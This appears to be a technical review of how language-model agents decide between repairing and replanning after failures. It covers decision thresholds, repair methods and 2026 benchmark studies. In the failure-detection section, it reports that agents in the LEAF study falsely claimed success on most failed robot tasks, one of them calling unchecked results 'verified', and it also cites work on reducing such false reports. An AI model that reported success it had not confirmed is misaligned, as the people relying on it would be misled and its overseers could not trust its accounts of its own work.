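For the five actions of the trip to meet Ana, the average is 3. For any plan, it is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through other actions. The average is highest for a serial plan and falls to 1 when all the actions are independent.

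When one action breaks, an average of 15.5 actions need rechecking in a serial plan of 30 actions, compared with 5.5 in a plan made of three separate chains of ten. With the baseline values and no penalty for changing the plan, an agent should replan if at least ten actions need rechecking. This happens when any of the first 21 actions breaks in the serial plan, but only when the first action of a chain breaks in the other. Tewari therefore suggests rewarding planners for producing parallel plans where the goal allows it.

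However, the footprint is only a worst case. An agent that used it as the damage depth would replan after the airline cancelled F1, even though switching to F2 would be enough. But the agent often can't know whether a substitute exists until it has searched for one, and that search is much of the work of repair.

### When replanning is free

Language models may make new plans very cheap. If replanning costs nothing and there is no stability price, the threshold falls to zero and the agent should replan after every disturbance. With a stability price, keeping a worse plan can still make sense. Rearranging the inequality shows how high the price has to be:

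σ ≥ [Δ(*d*) + *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) − *c*<sub>P</sub>] / (*n*[δ<sub>P</sub> − δ<sub>R</sub>(*d*)]).

With half the plan damaged, the baseline figures favour repair only if the penalty for changing the plan is at least 0.12. If replanning becomes free, that minimum rises to 0.27. An agent whose designer had set the penalty at 0.2 would then switch from repairing such plans to replacing them, even though the changes would affect the people relying on those plans no less than before.

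This result follows almost directly from Tewari's model, in which replanning always finds the best available plan. If replanning also takes no effort, the only possible objection is that it changes the plan. Cushing and Kambhampati made the same argument informally in 2005. The one exception is that the agent has no reason to prefer a new plan if small repairs also take no effort and lose no quality.

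To favour repair over replanning, the price must also depend on the size of the change. If the traveller's employer charges €20 to review any revised itinerary, the charge is the same after repair and replanning, so it only makes leaving the plan alone or giving up more attractive.

### Measuring the damage first

An agent often knows that something has gone wrong but not how badly. Checking the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change its decision. Suppose, with the baseline costs and no stability price, that the damage is equally likely to be 20% or 50%. Repair is worth 38.41 at 20% damage and 34.56 at 50%, an average of 36.49. Replanning is worth 37, so an agent that doesn't check should replan. An agent that checks can repair at 20% and replan at 50%, for an average of 37.71. It should therefore check if checking costs less than the difference of 0.71.

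If the damage is either 50% or 80%, replanning is better than repair in both cases, so checking which it is has no value. Always replanning is therefore sensible for an agent whose disruptions are reliably severe, as long as a new plan is worth more than giving up.

### Repeated repairs

Tewari's second model covers a series of disruptions. Small mismatches between the plan and the world build up, and each has a running cost. A repair removes the mismatch but adds to the "patch debt", the number of repairs since the last new plan. This debt also has a running cost. A new plan removes the mismatch and resets the debt to zero.

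If every revision has some fixed cost, the agent should ignore small mismatches, even though it would not choose its present plan if it could start again for free. Tewari works this out exactly for two periods. If a revision costs κ and there is a probability *p* that another shock will hit in the second period whatever the agent does, the agent should put up with a mismatch that costs up to

κ / (2 − *p*)

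per period. With a revision cost of €10, this limit is €5 if no further shock is coming and €10 if one is certain, because a repair that will soon be undone is worth less. In simulations of the longer model, more frequent shocks made the agent more tolerant in 22 of 25 cases. Cautious agents did better in fast-changing versions of Tileworld, but only when planning took no time, and there is no reason to tolerate a mismatch when revising is free.

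Patch debt eventually makes a new plan the better choice. In an invented example, a repair costs 1, a new plan costs 4, and each repair adds 0.1 to the cost of every remaining step. With 20 steps left, the first repair costs 1 + 2 = 3, so the agent should repair. If 20 steps still remain at the next disruption, another repair would cost 1 + 4 = 5, counting the debt from both repairs, so the agent should rebuild. This example ignores later disruptions, which Tewari's model includes. If the running cost of the debt levels off at a low enough value, the agent may never need to rebuild.

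Patch debt is an assumption, though. A repair can also simplify a plan, and Tewari concedes that the result may then fail.

### Older rules for machines and factories

Engineers have studied a similar choice for broken machines since at least the 1960s. Under a repair-cost limit, a mechanic estimates the cost of a repair and replaces the machine if the estimate exceeds a set limit. In *The Lorenz Transform Approach to the Optimal Repair-Cost Limit Replacement Policy*, Dohi, Othman and colleagues (2001) trace this idea to work on army vehicles and prove that, under certain conditions, there is exactly one best limit. This limit can differ from the price of a new machine. In one of their examples, it is $0.79 for a part that costs $0.40 to order, because a repaired part lasts 1.2 days on average and a new one lasts only 0.45.

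The rule for patch debt has a counterpart too. Nakagawa (1981), in *Generalized Models for Determining Optimal Number of Minimal Repairs Before Replacement*, considers a machine that fails more often as it ages. Each repair gets it running again but leaves it as worn as before. For a common model of ageing, the owner should replace the machine at failure number

*k*\* = ⌊(*c*<sub>2</sub>/*c*<sub>1</sub> − 1) / (*b* − 1)⌋ + 1,

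where *c*<sub>1</sub> is the cost of a repair, *c*<sub>2</sub> is the cost of a replacement, *b* > 1 describes how fast the machine ages, and the brackets mean rounding down. If a replacement costs ten times as much as a repair and *b* = 2, the owner should repair the first nine failures and replace the machine at the tenth. If it ages faster, with *b* = 4, the owner should replace it at the fourth. An owner can estimate *b* from failure records, whereas nobody has yet measured how patch debt grows in an agent's plan.

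These rules include no penalty for instability, because a new machine doesn't need to match the old one. But changes to a factory schedule do matter. Görgülü (1993) points out in *Reactive Scheduling in Cellular Manufacturing Systems* that factories buy materials and plan their delivery around the original schedule, so a new schedule may call for parts that have not arrived.

After a disruption, match-up scheduling returns to the old schedule at a later time. *Matchup Scheduling with Multiple Resources, Release Dates and Disruptions* (Bean, Birge and colleagues, 1991) gives conditions under which this is optimal. The method also did well on practical test problems against a fixed schedule and against rescheduling that considered only the near future. Görgülü compares it to a long motorway journey, where getting back onto the fast road is worth a detour. The meeting point should not be too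 far ahead, because the scheduler then has more to rearrange while the factory waits.

For the trip, the traveller could choose 14:00 as the meeting point, when the new plan rejoins the original. Everything before then may change, as long as the traveller is in the reserved room on time. This limits how long the plan differs from the original, which is what Ana cares about, while Tewari's stability price limits how many actions differ.

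### How far to trust the threshold

Tewari tested the formulas on thousands of randomly generated cases and found no violations. These tests show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they involved no deployed agents, and the baseline costs were not estimated from data. Tewari makes only qualitative comparisons between the model's predictions and two published sets of experiments, including a benchmark of travel-planning agents. Tewari also works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that he or she may hold investments whose value the paper's themes could affect. The missing measurements are a bigger concern than this possible conflict of interest, because readers can check the proofs themselves.

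Tewari assumes that repair never changes more of the plan than replanning does, but in Saetti and Scala's Termes problems, the planner Lama changed almost twice as much when repairing. The basic model also assumes that replanning always succeeds, though Tewari relaxes this in an extension. If a new plan fails one time in ten and failure leaves the agent with the value of giving up (20) instead of the value of success (40), the effective cost of replanning rises from 3 to 3 + 0.1 × (40 − 20) = 5. With no stability price and repairs that always work, the threshold then rises from 0.32 to 0.47.

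The stability penalty, which the designer sets by hand, is the hardest quantity to justify. Halving it from 0.25 lowers the threshold from 0.65 to about 0.51, and doubling it raises the threshold to about 0.88.

Even a well-chosen penalty for changing a plan can protect the wrong parts of it, because Tewari measures change by action-set distance. The two revisions of the trip that change three actions would get the same penalty, although only one of them wastes Ana's ticket. Scheduling researchers have used more selective measures. *On the comparison of plans* (2010) describes one that counts only operations that start earlier than planned, and another that counts only changes in when whole jobs finish. If the meeting is the job, the second measure is zero for the revision that keeps the 14:00 meeting and most of a day for the other. Penalizing such changes would fit the model just as well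 and would better reflect what Ana relies on.

### When to stop checking and repairing

In Tewari's model, repairing an undamaged plan takes no work and does no harm, but a language model can do considerable harm by trying to repair one. In many agents, one model call checks a plan and another revises it, and these steps repeat until the plan passes. If the checker wrongly rejects a good plan, the reviser may break it, and the checker may then accept the broken version.

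Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule for stopping such loops. Let *b* now be the probability that the current plan is valid, α the probability that a repair fixes an invalid plan, and β the probability that a repair breaks a valid one. One more repair changes the probability of having a valid plan by

(1 − *b*)α − *b*β,

so the agent should stop once *b* ≥ α/(α + β). In their experiments, this limit ranged from 0.29 with a harmful reviser to 0.95 with a good one. No fixed confidence level would therefore suit every agent.

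The agent estimates *b* by checking the plan several times and allowing for the checker's errors. Suppose that 70% of initial plans are valid, and the checker accepts 80% of valid plans and 40% of invalid ones. If it accepts a plan in five of eight checks, the probability that the plan is valid is about 73%. If it accepts the plan in only three, the probability is about 7%. With a limit of 0.29, the agent should keep the plan in the first case and repair it in the second. With a limit of 0.95, it should repair the plan in both cases.

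Wu and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics, programming and tool use. They also tested a cautious fallback that replaces the best plan so far only if a new one passes at least five more of the eight checks. The table shows the percentage of valid final answers in four of the settings. The stress tests used deliberately mismatched prompts.

| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | Stopping rule | Cautious fallback |
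|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen2.5 3B, favourable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| School maths, Qwen2.5 3B, stress test | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| School maths, Llama 3 8B, stress test | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Tool use, single turn | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

In the Qwen stress test, the stopping rule made an average of 0.72 repairs per problem. It did far better than always repairing five times, but its small lead over no repair could be due to chance. The rule failed with Llama because the checker accepted valid and invalid plans almost equally often, so its votes gave almost no information about whether a plan was valid. Even with a much more accurate checker, five forced repairs reduced valid answers in school maths from 72.7% to 9.7%.

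These were small models from 2024 and earlier, and the stress tests were designed to make repair go wrong, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents damage good plans. The rule also needs examples of plans before and after repair, labelled as valid or invalid, to estimate α and β. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 pairs. A company that runs the same kind of task thousands of times could collect these examples, but an agent handling an unusual trip would have to guess α and β.

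## How language-model agents revise a plan after a failed step

An agent can use Wu and colleagues' rule to decide whether to attempt another repair. How it can make the repair depends on the form of its plan. The plan may exist only in the running text of the conversation, or the agent may store it as a to-do list, a program, or a formal plan that other software can check. The table shows what each form allows after the airline cancels F1.

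| Form | How the agent stores the trip | What it can do after the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Running text | Remarks such as "next I'll take the bus", scattered among tool calls and their results | Write another remark and try another action |
| To-do list | "Fly to the city, check in, set up the meeting" | Retry an item, continue from the last finished one, or write a new list |
| Program | Code with a test after each stage, such as "is the traveller at the airport?" | Stop at the failed test, rewrite the code and resume from that stage |
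| Formal plan | Actions with preconditions and effects | Have a program work out which actions still fit and fill the gap |

### Early methods

In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues had a model alternate between writing thoughts, taking actions and reading the results. The plan existed only in the thoughts, so the model could revise it at any step, but the model often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed ReAct's success in planning tasks to the close similarity between the example tasks in the prompt and the new task, rather than to the alternation.

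*Reflexion* (2023) added a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it at the start of the next attempt. This helps with the next attempt but not with the one that is failing. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines the two methods and lets the model write a lesson after any failed action, without waiting for the whole attempt to fail. The agent keeps the last three lessons.

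*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) has the model write its plan as a Python function with a test after each subgoal. If a test fails, the model receives a report on the current situation, rewrites the function and chooses which subgoal to resume from. In one household task, the agent could not wash a lettuce because it wasn't at a sink, so the model added a walk to the sink and resumed from the third subgoal. Newer systems also resume partway through a plan, but they use stricter checks or train the model to make repairs.

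### Retrying and replanning

Retrying the same action makes sense if the fault is temporary, such as a booking site that times out, but makes things worse if the action went through with the wrong result. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues handle the two cases differently in a travel-booking demonstration in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*. A classical planner makes the plan, and a language-model agent makes each booking. The agent receives the plan's causal links so it can choose a flight or hotel that suits the later steps.

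In Daneshi and colleagues' system, the agent tries again if it fails to book anything. If it books something other than what the plan specified, perhaps because the planned hotel was over budget, the system treats that booking as fixed and has the planner replan the rest. If two bookings clash in time, the system removes the last one and replans. It cannot yet undo earlier bookings to free up money when nothing affordable is left. Daneshi and colleagues report no success rates.

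An agent with only a to-do list has to judge for itself whether the plan can be saved. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, studied this with 104 tasks on live websites. After the agent works on a subgoal, a language model checks whether the agent has achieved it. If the subgoal keeps failing, the agent either continues from the last subgoal it achieved or writes a new list.

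With GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, 34% of actions changed nothing on the page, and about a tenth of failures came from repeating the same action more than three times. One round of replanning substantially improved the success rate. The revised plans were easier to carry out, probably because the agent had seen the websites by then, but they were less like human experts' plans.

Aghzal and colleagues also compared plans written in ordinary language with plans written in PDDL, the standard language for describing problems to classical planners. In the ordinary-language plans, the share of steps with no counterpart in the human plan rose from 29.4% to 35.0% after replanning. In the PDDL plans, that share stayed at 15.4%, but the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some may have been missing because the agent had already completed them. No classical planner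 checked the PDDL plans, so they lacked the guarantees that usually come with PDDL.

A better plan would not have prevented most of the failures. Even with the human plans, the agent completed only 36.4% of the tasks, because it often clicked on the wrong things or followed links that didn't exist.

### Rewriting the remaining steps from a checkpoint

Mazaheri (2026), in *REPOT*, starts from a method in which a model writes a program that prints a complete list of moves. A single illegal move makes the whole list useless. RePoT tries to save the part before it:

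1. The model writes the program, which prints the moves.
2. A simulator carries out the moves until one is illegal or the list ends.
3. If the goal has not been reached, the model receives the last valid state, up to four of the moves that led there, the moves now allowed and the error message. It then writes new moves from that state.

To test which of this information matters, Mazaheri followed correct plans for about a third of their length, inserted one wrong move and asked a model to recover. The table shows the percentage of 550 such errors that each model recovered from.

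| What the model had to work with | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No error message and no checkpoint | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Error message only | 20.7 | 3.1 |
| Last valid state and the wrong move | 83.1 | 40.4 |
| RePoT | 80.7 | 59.6 |
| RePoT without the earlier moves | 76.9 | 53.8 |
| RePoT, but starting again from the initial state | 82.4 | 94.5 |

With Gemini, RePoT recovered from 80.7% of the errors, compared with 20.7% for the error message alone. Mazaheri attributes the improvement to information from a trusted checkpoint. In the last row, however, both models did better when they started again from the beginning, and GPT-5.4 mini did far better. The test therefore supports giving the model reliable information about the state, but not keeping the first part of the plan. Access to a reliable simulator isn't enough either, since a method in which the model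 proposed one move at a time and the simulator accepted or rejected it recovered from only 13.1% and 4.5% of the errors.

Mazaheri also tested RePoT on the models' own mistakes, using 775 puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and block stacking. The most useful comparison is with a second attempt from scratch, which also needs at most two model calls.

| Model | One attempt | Second attempt from scratch | RePoT |
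|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 86.3 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3 | 84.1 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 58.7 | 68.0 | 61.4 |

RePoT was clearly better than a second attempt only with Gemini, and it was clearly worse with GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. The other two differences could be due to chance. RePoT tends to help when the first plan begins with many valid moves, so Mazaheri is trying a version that starts over if less than 15% of the moves are valid.

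Among classical programs, RePoT is closest to GPG, which replaces only the middle of a plan. RePoT also keeps the beginning, but it discards everything after the error and doesn't show the model what it discarded. If someone took the meeting room, RePoT would keep the flight, the bus and the check-in, and rewrite the reservation and the message. If the airline cancelled F1, there would be no valid beginning to keep, so the model would plan the trip from scratch and could easily move the meeting.

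In a puzzle, the valid moves have been proposed but not yet carried out, so keeping them is a form of repair. But on a real trip, the steps before a failure have usually already happened, so rewriting everything after them is replanning from scratch. RePoT also needs a simulator that predicts the result of every action exactly, which nobody has for airlines and hotels.

### Training a model on repairs that worked

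A model that has to fix a plan often just rewords the step that failed. *World State Generator* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct this through training. In its system, a plan is a series of conditions in ordinary language, such as "the invoice has been located" and "the invoice has been submitted for payment". One model tries to achieve the next condition, and another checks whether it holds. If it doesn't, the planner receives the goal, the conditions achieved so far, the failed condition and a description of what the checker found instead. The planner then rewrites the remaining conditions.

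If the payment system rejects an invoice because it is still a draft, a good repair requires the invoice to be approved before it is submitted and keeps the rest of the plan.

To collect such repairs, Jeong and colleagues built artificial worlds in seven domains, including physical tasks, web search and office databases. They used only worlds in which the goal was achievable, and a program enforced each world's rules. Three open models made 226,316 attempts and 775,180 repairs. The researchers kept 238,563 repairs after which the agent achieved at least one condition of the revised plan. This is a weak standard for a successful repair, since fewer than half of the repairs kept came from attempts that reached the goal.

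They then trained two models on the repairs and tested them on seven benchmarks that had supplied no training data. The baseline was the same model in the same system, given instructions but no training. The untrained model wrote the first plan in both conditions, so only the repairs differed. The table shows the scores, each on the benchmark's own scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 31B, untrained | Gemma 4 31B, trained | Qwen3.6 27B, untrained | Qwen3.6 27B, trained |
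|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (conversations with users) | 42.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 | 76.6 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 35.8 | 44.4 | 36.4 | 46.8 |
| ToolSandbox (tool use) | 64.3 | 72.5 | 64.7 | 69.6 |
| PlanBench-XL (large sets of tools) | 38.5 | 53.9 | 16.1 | 48.0 |
| REAL (simulated websites) | 27.7 | 37.3 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| DeepPlanning (shopping) | 48.5 | 59.0 | 29.1 | 51.2 |
| AgentBoard (formal planning problems) | 53.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 61.7 |

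Training helped in every case, by 3.4 to 31.9 points. On the simulated websites, it also reduced the share of Gemma's repairs that reworded the failed condition from 38% to 19%. The trained planner's revisions kept more of the old plan, with overlap rising from 0.29 to 0.49, although training did not reward stability. A repair that only adds the missing condition can leave most of the old plan in place.

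The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from learning to use failure reports and how much from practice in writing plans as conditions. Better repairs also help less when other parts of the system fail. Jeong and colleagues manually reviewed failed attempts on ScienceWorld and DeepPlanning. In 45% of them, the acting model failed to bring about a correctly written condition. In another 20%, the checker rejected a condition that already held, which triggered an unnecessary repair.

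SIPE and PRIAR make the same kind of repair, but they store the preconditions, so they would identify the need for approval before anyone submitted an invoice. The trained planner may get this information only from the rejection. That does little harm when the payment system rejects a draft, but a traveller who learns at the hotel desk that only guests can reserve meeting rooms may already have paid for a different hotel.

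### Editing a marked region

Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills in many positions at once, using the text on both sides. This seems well suited to replacing the middle of a plan. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *PLAN-AND-PATCH* by comparing a diffusion model, DreamReasoner-8B, with a left-to-right model of the same size, Qwen3-8B. Both models received the text before and after each gap.

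The planner writes a plan with labelled subgoals and steps, and each step includes an action and its expected result. A separate model, the executor, carries out the plan. If the plan fails, the executor marks the steps to change and explains why, and the planner rewrites only those steps. For the cancelled flight, the executor could mark "take flight F1" and leave the other four actions unmarked.

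The diffusion model did best on Natural Plan, a set of travel and scheduling problems for which neither model had special training. Kumar and colleagues blanked out parts of correct plans and had the models fill them in. The diffusion model produced a valid plan in 53.7% of 2,661 cases and the left-to-right model in 27.0%. The whole advantage came from trips, where the diffusion model scored 93.3% and the left-to-right model 35.7%. On meeting schedules, they scored 18.1% and 19.2%. Filling these gaps was easier than repairing a broken plan, because the gaps were marked and the rest of the plan was correct.

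Kumar and colleagues then trained both models to write and repair plans for ALFWorld, a simulated household, and TextCraft, a crafting game. The diffusion model wrote complete plans 39–46% faster, but its plans were not clearly better. The next table shows the percentage of failed plans that succeeded after one repair. Either a judge with access to a correct plan marked the steps to change, or the executor marked them using the record of what had happened.

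| Test and who marked the steps | Diffusion | Left-to-right |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, judge | 31.7 | 32.5 |
| ALFWorld, executor | 14.3 | 17.5 |
| TextCraft, judge | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| TextCraft, executor | 24.5 | 30.6 |

In ALFWorld, repair worked only about half as often when the executor had to find the faulty steps itself as when a judge marked them. In TextCraft, repair worked more often when the executor found them, but that result covers only 49 plans. Kumar and colleagues also report that, with the executor marking the steps, repair raised the diffusion model's overall success in ALFWorld from 44.0% to 59.9%. But all four of their overall figures are exactly what the judge's repair rates would produce, so an agent working alone would probably score below 59.9% in ALFWorld.

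Many of the failed plans may not have needed repair. The diffusion model's ALFWorld plans succeeded 44.0% of the time when the small Qwen model carried them out, and 96.3% of the time when Claude Sonnet 5 did. An agent that edits the plan after every failure will often change a good plan because of a mistake in carrying it out.

The edits also changed steps that the agent had already completed. In ALFWorld, only about 40% of the repaired plans were readable and left every completed step unchanged. These changes did no harm in the tests because each repaired plan was run from the beginning, but on a real trip an agent cannot change a flight that the traveller has already taken.

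GPG accepts a new middle section only if the agent can then carry out the rest of the plan, while Plan-and-Patch guarantees only that the unmarked text stays the same. Under Plan-and-Patch, if the executor marks only the flight and the new flight lands at the city's other airport, the plan will still include a bus from the usual airport.

### What is missing without preconditions and links

A classical repair program could detect the wrong bus from the stored preconditions, but if the plan is in ordinary language, a language model has to notice the problem by reading. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that classical repair could find a new plan that obeys safety rules, but that it needs a formal plan, and somebody would have to build a reliable translation to and from ordinary language.

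*GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets the missing information from the agent's skills, which are reusable procedures such as "book a flight". A developer describes once what each skill requires and what it changes. For each task, a language model proposes the skills to use, and the system links them wherever one supplies what another requires. When a step fails, the system chooses among five repairs, most of which closely resemble repairs in SIPE.

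| GraSP's repair | In the trip | Closest repair in SIPE |
|---|---|---|
| Change the details of a step | Book F2 instead of F1 | REINSTANTIATE |
| Insert a missing prerequisite | Check in before reserving the room | RETRY |
| Substitute another skill with the needed effects | Take a train instead of a flight | POP-REDO |
| Skip a step whose result already exists | A friend has driven the traveller to the hotel | POP-REMOVE |
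| Change the links between steps | Reserve the room before the flight, by telephone | None |

Xia and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to see what each contributed. The scores are for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model.

| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 80.6 | 84.9 |
| No local repair | 78.6 | 82.9 |
| A whole new plan instead of local repair | 77.4 | 81.8 |
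| No graph of links | 76.8 | 81.5 |

Replanning from scratch scored about a point lower than making no local repair, which Xia and colleagues attribute to a new plan discarding finished work and repeating it. The complete system's scores varied by about a point between runs, so this difference could be noise, but local repair's three-point lead over replanning is more convincing. In 387 cases from a commercial system, 8.7% failed because dependent steps were in the wrong order when the agent used an unlinked set of skills, compared with 1.8% with GraSP. The share that failed because the agent chose the wrong skill hardly changed.

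Other systems have a language model supply the links. In *SDA-PLANNER* (2025), a model or a database lists the preconditions and effects of each action, and the agent uses them to diagnose errors and replan. The planner in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) records causal links, required orderings and possible conflicts as it builds the plan, then uses them to make local revisions. Errors or gaps in the model's knowledge carry over to the links. If that knowledge doesn't include the hotel's rule that only guests can reserve rooms, the model will not link the check-in to the reservation, and a repair that changes the hotel may leave the old reservation in place.

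Once a plan is fully formal, much of the repair can be done without a language model. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) includes five ordinary programs that fix PDDL plans within milliseconds. They correct swapped details, reorder actions, remove redundant ones, delete any actions after the goal is reached, and call a classical planner to fill a gap between two valid parts.

Links also help find where an error began, which may be several steps before the failure appears. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) selects a region of the plan's graph and gives a language model only that region and the links that cross its boundary. The model then identifies the step that introduced the error. In the simulated tests, a repair set the errors of the selected steps to zero, so the results measure how well the method finds the right steps, not whether it can write better ones.

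## How often language-model agents notice and recover from failures

To recover from a failure, an agent has to notice it, find its cause and act on it. Suppose the agent managing the trip to meet Ana needs a flight on 6 May and enters "6/5", which the booking site reads as 5 June. The site confirms the booking. The agent has to notice the wrong date in the confirmation, work out that the site puts the month first, and book again with the numbers swapped. An agent that notices the wrong date but doesn't find the cause may cancel the flight and enter "6/5" again.

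Success rates alone don't show which of these abilities an agent lacks. Several studies from 2026 measure them at least partly separately.

### Noticing a failure

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 tasks with simulated tools for jobs such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, each with and without extended reasoning. In most runs, one tool call went wrong. It timed out, reported that the tool was unavailable, rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20–60%. Another model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

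| Fault | Agent reported a problem (%) | Same final state as a normal run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 63.3 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 |

Agents nearly always noticed an error message, whatever its content, but missed about 40% of wrong values. They may have caught some of the others by chance, since they also reported a problem in 27% of cases where nothing was wrong.

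Judged by end state, only the missing tool clearly did harm, because even two normal runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. The end state reflects what the agent changes but not what it tells people. If an agent reads a wrong departure time and passes it on, the traveller may miss the flight even though the booking is correct.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with stronger models. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ToolMaze, their benchmark of 400 tasks with simulated tools. A faulty tool returned either an error message or a nonsensical result, such as a negative number of items in stock. Temporary faults affected only the first call, and permanent ones affected every call. An agent recovered if it retried after a temporary fault, worked around a permanent one, or stopped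 when no workaround existed. The table shows the average recovery rate when the prompt warned agents that tools might fail.

| Fault | Error message | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

Agents did worse without the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when all the tools worked. Without the warning, it completed 49% after a temporary error message and 6% after a temporary wrong result, compared with 76% and 28% with the warning.

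Kraishan also gave two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 a one-line warning to check each result. It didn't help, as they noticed 60.6% of wrong values without it and 59.6% with it. The ToolMaze warning was more detailed. It told agents what to look for in a result, that other tools might do the same job, and when to stop. Many of the wrong results in ToolMaze were also more obvious because they were physically impossible or unrelated to the request. Differences in the warnings, the errors or the models could explain why only the ToolMaze warning worked.

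A robot often gets no error message when something goes wrong. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated robot arm using camera images and movement commands. Each of the 40 tasks contains a trap that defeats the obvious approach. In one, the robot has to put cubes into two boxes, but an almost invisible lid covers one box, so cubes placed there rest on the lid. In another, a phone has transparent end caps that make it too long for the box that seems to fit. The agent learns whether it has succeeded only after it declares the task finished or runs out of time.

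On these two tasks, agents claimed success on 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the agent noticed something odd and explained it away. For example, Opus 5.5 noticed that the arm kept stopping early, concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box, and let go. It later reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified". Agents had looked at the scene after the last release in only 14% of the false claims.

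In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) study false reports separately from recovery in 100 tasks where a required tool has already failed. Agents made far fewer false reports under a policy that tied their claims to the evidence they had, and they still gave useful answers.

### Finding the cause

LEAF gives the clearest evidence on diagnosis and includes some of the strongest models of late 2026. Each model tried three versions of every task, with up to three attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra completed 50.0% on the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts. The corresponding figures were 47.5% and 82.5% for Opus 5.5, and 26.7% and 54.2% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5.

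The two leading models were good at fixing ordinary errors. GPT-6 Astra made and repaired an error in 87% of its first-attempt successes. But on first attempts, both completed only 20% of the tasks with deceptive shapes and 33% of those with hidden physical properties, such as an off-centre weight.

After failing, agents often repeated the choice that had caused the failure. In one task, a card tips off a shelf if the robot slides it out heavy end first. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 repeated this mistake in 10 of 11 retries. In 36 attempts at a task with a covered box, no agent removed the lid. Of the attempts in which the GPT and Opus models missed the cause, they blamed a clumsy movement in 51% and adjusted the speed, force or distance. In another 33%, they treated the anomaly as a normal part of the scene.

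To find out what the agents were missing, Xie and colleagues took failed first attempts from eight tasks and gave the records to fresh agents, which had one more try. They tested four levels of feedback, each including everything from the level before:

1. The attempt failed.
2. How far the result was from the goal, such as the distance between an object and its target.
3. The hidden cause, for example that cubes released over the box stop on a lid.
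4. A repair that had worked in simulation.

The table shows the percentage of retries that succeeded.

| Feedback | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 28.6 | 43.3 | 27.8 |
| Plus the measured error | 50.0 | 53.3 | 25.0 |
| Plus the hidden cause | 71.4 | 93.3 | 61.1 |
| Plus a working repair | 85.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 |

Every agent had the information that the earlier attempt had failed, so the differences between rows reflect how well the agents diagnosed and acted on the failure, not whether they noticed it. Given the cause, Opus 5.5 almost always worked out a repair itself. Xie and colleagues think that giving the two Claude models a ready-made repair caused them to follow instructions too rigidly, but the drop is only three runs out of 30 for Opus and one out of 36 for Sonnet. The columns are not directly comparable, because each model retried its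 own failures.

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) reports a similar effect with unreliable software tools. When agents that had failed a task were given a hint explaining what was wrong with the tools, accuracy rose by 25.5 to 35.5 points across five models, recovering roughly 60–80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. Ten extra rounds without the hint helped less. But the hint told agents both that a tool was faulty and what the fault was, so this test can't separate noticing a fault from diagnosing it.

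### Acting on it

Knowing the cause of a failure helps an agent less if it can't carry out the repair. Sonnet 5.5 still failed 39% of its retries after learning the cause. Its first grasp of an object succeeded only 30% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's first grasp succeeded only 40% of the time, but it fixed its own slips twice as often as Opus 5.5 and did about as well overall.

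Agents also have to choose the right kind of response. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested how six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters respond to temporary errors, for which a retry makes sense. Five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. The robot agents, by contrast, kept repeating a choice that could not work. In Kraishan's study, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the kind of fault. But they nearly always changed the inputs, and made identical calls in less than 2% of runs.

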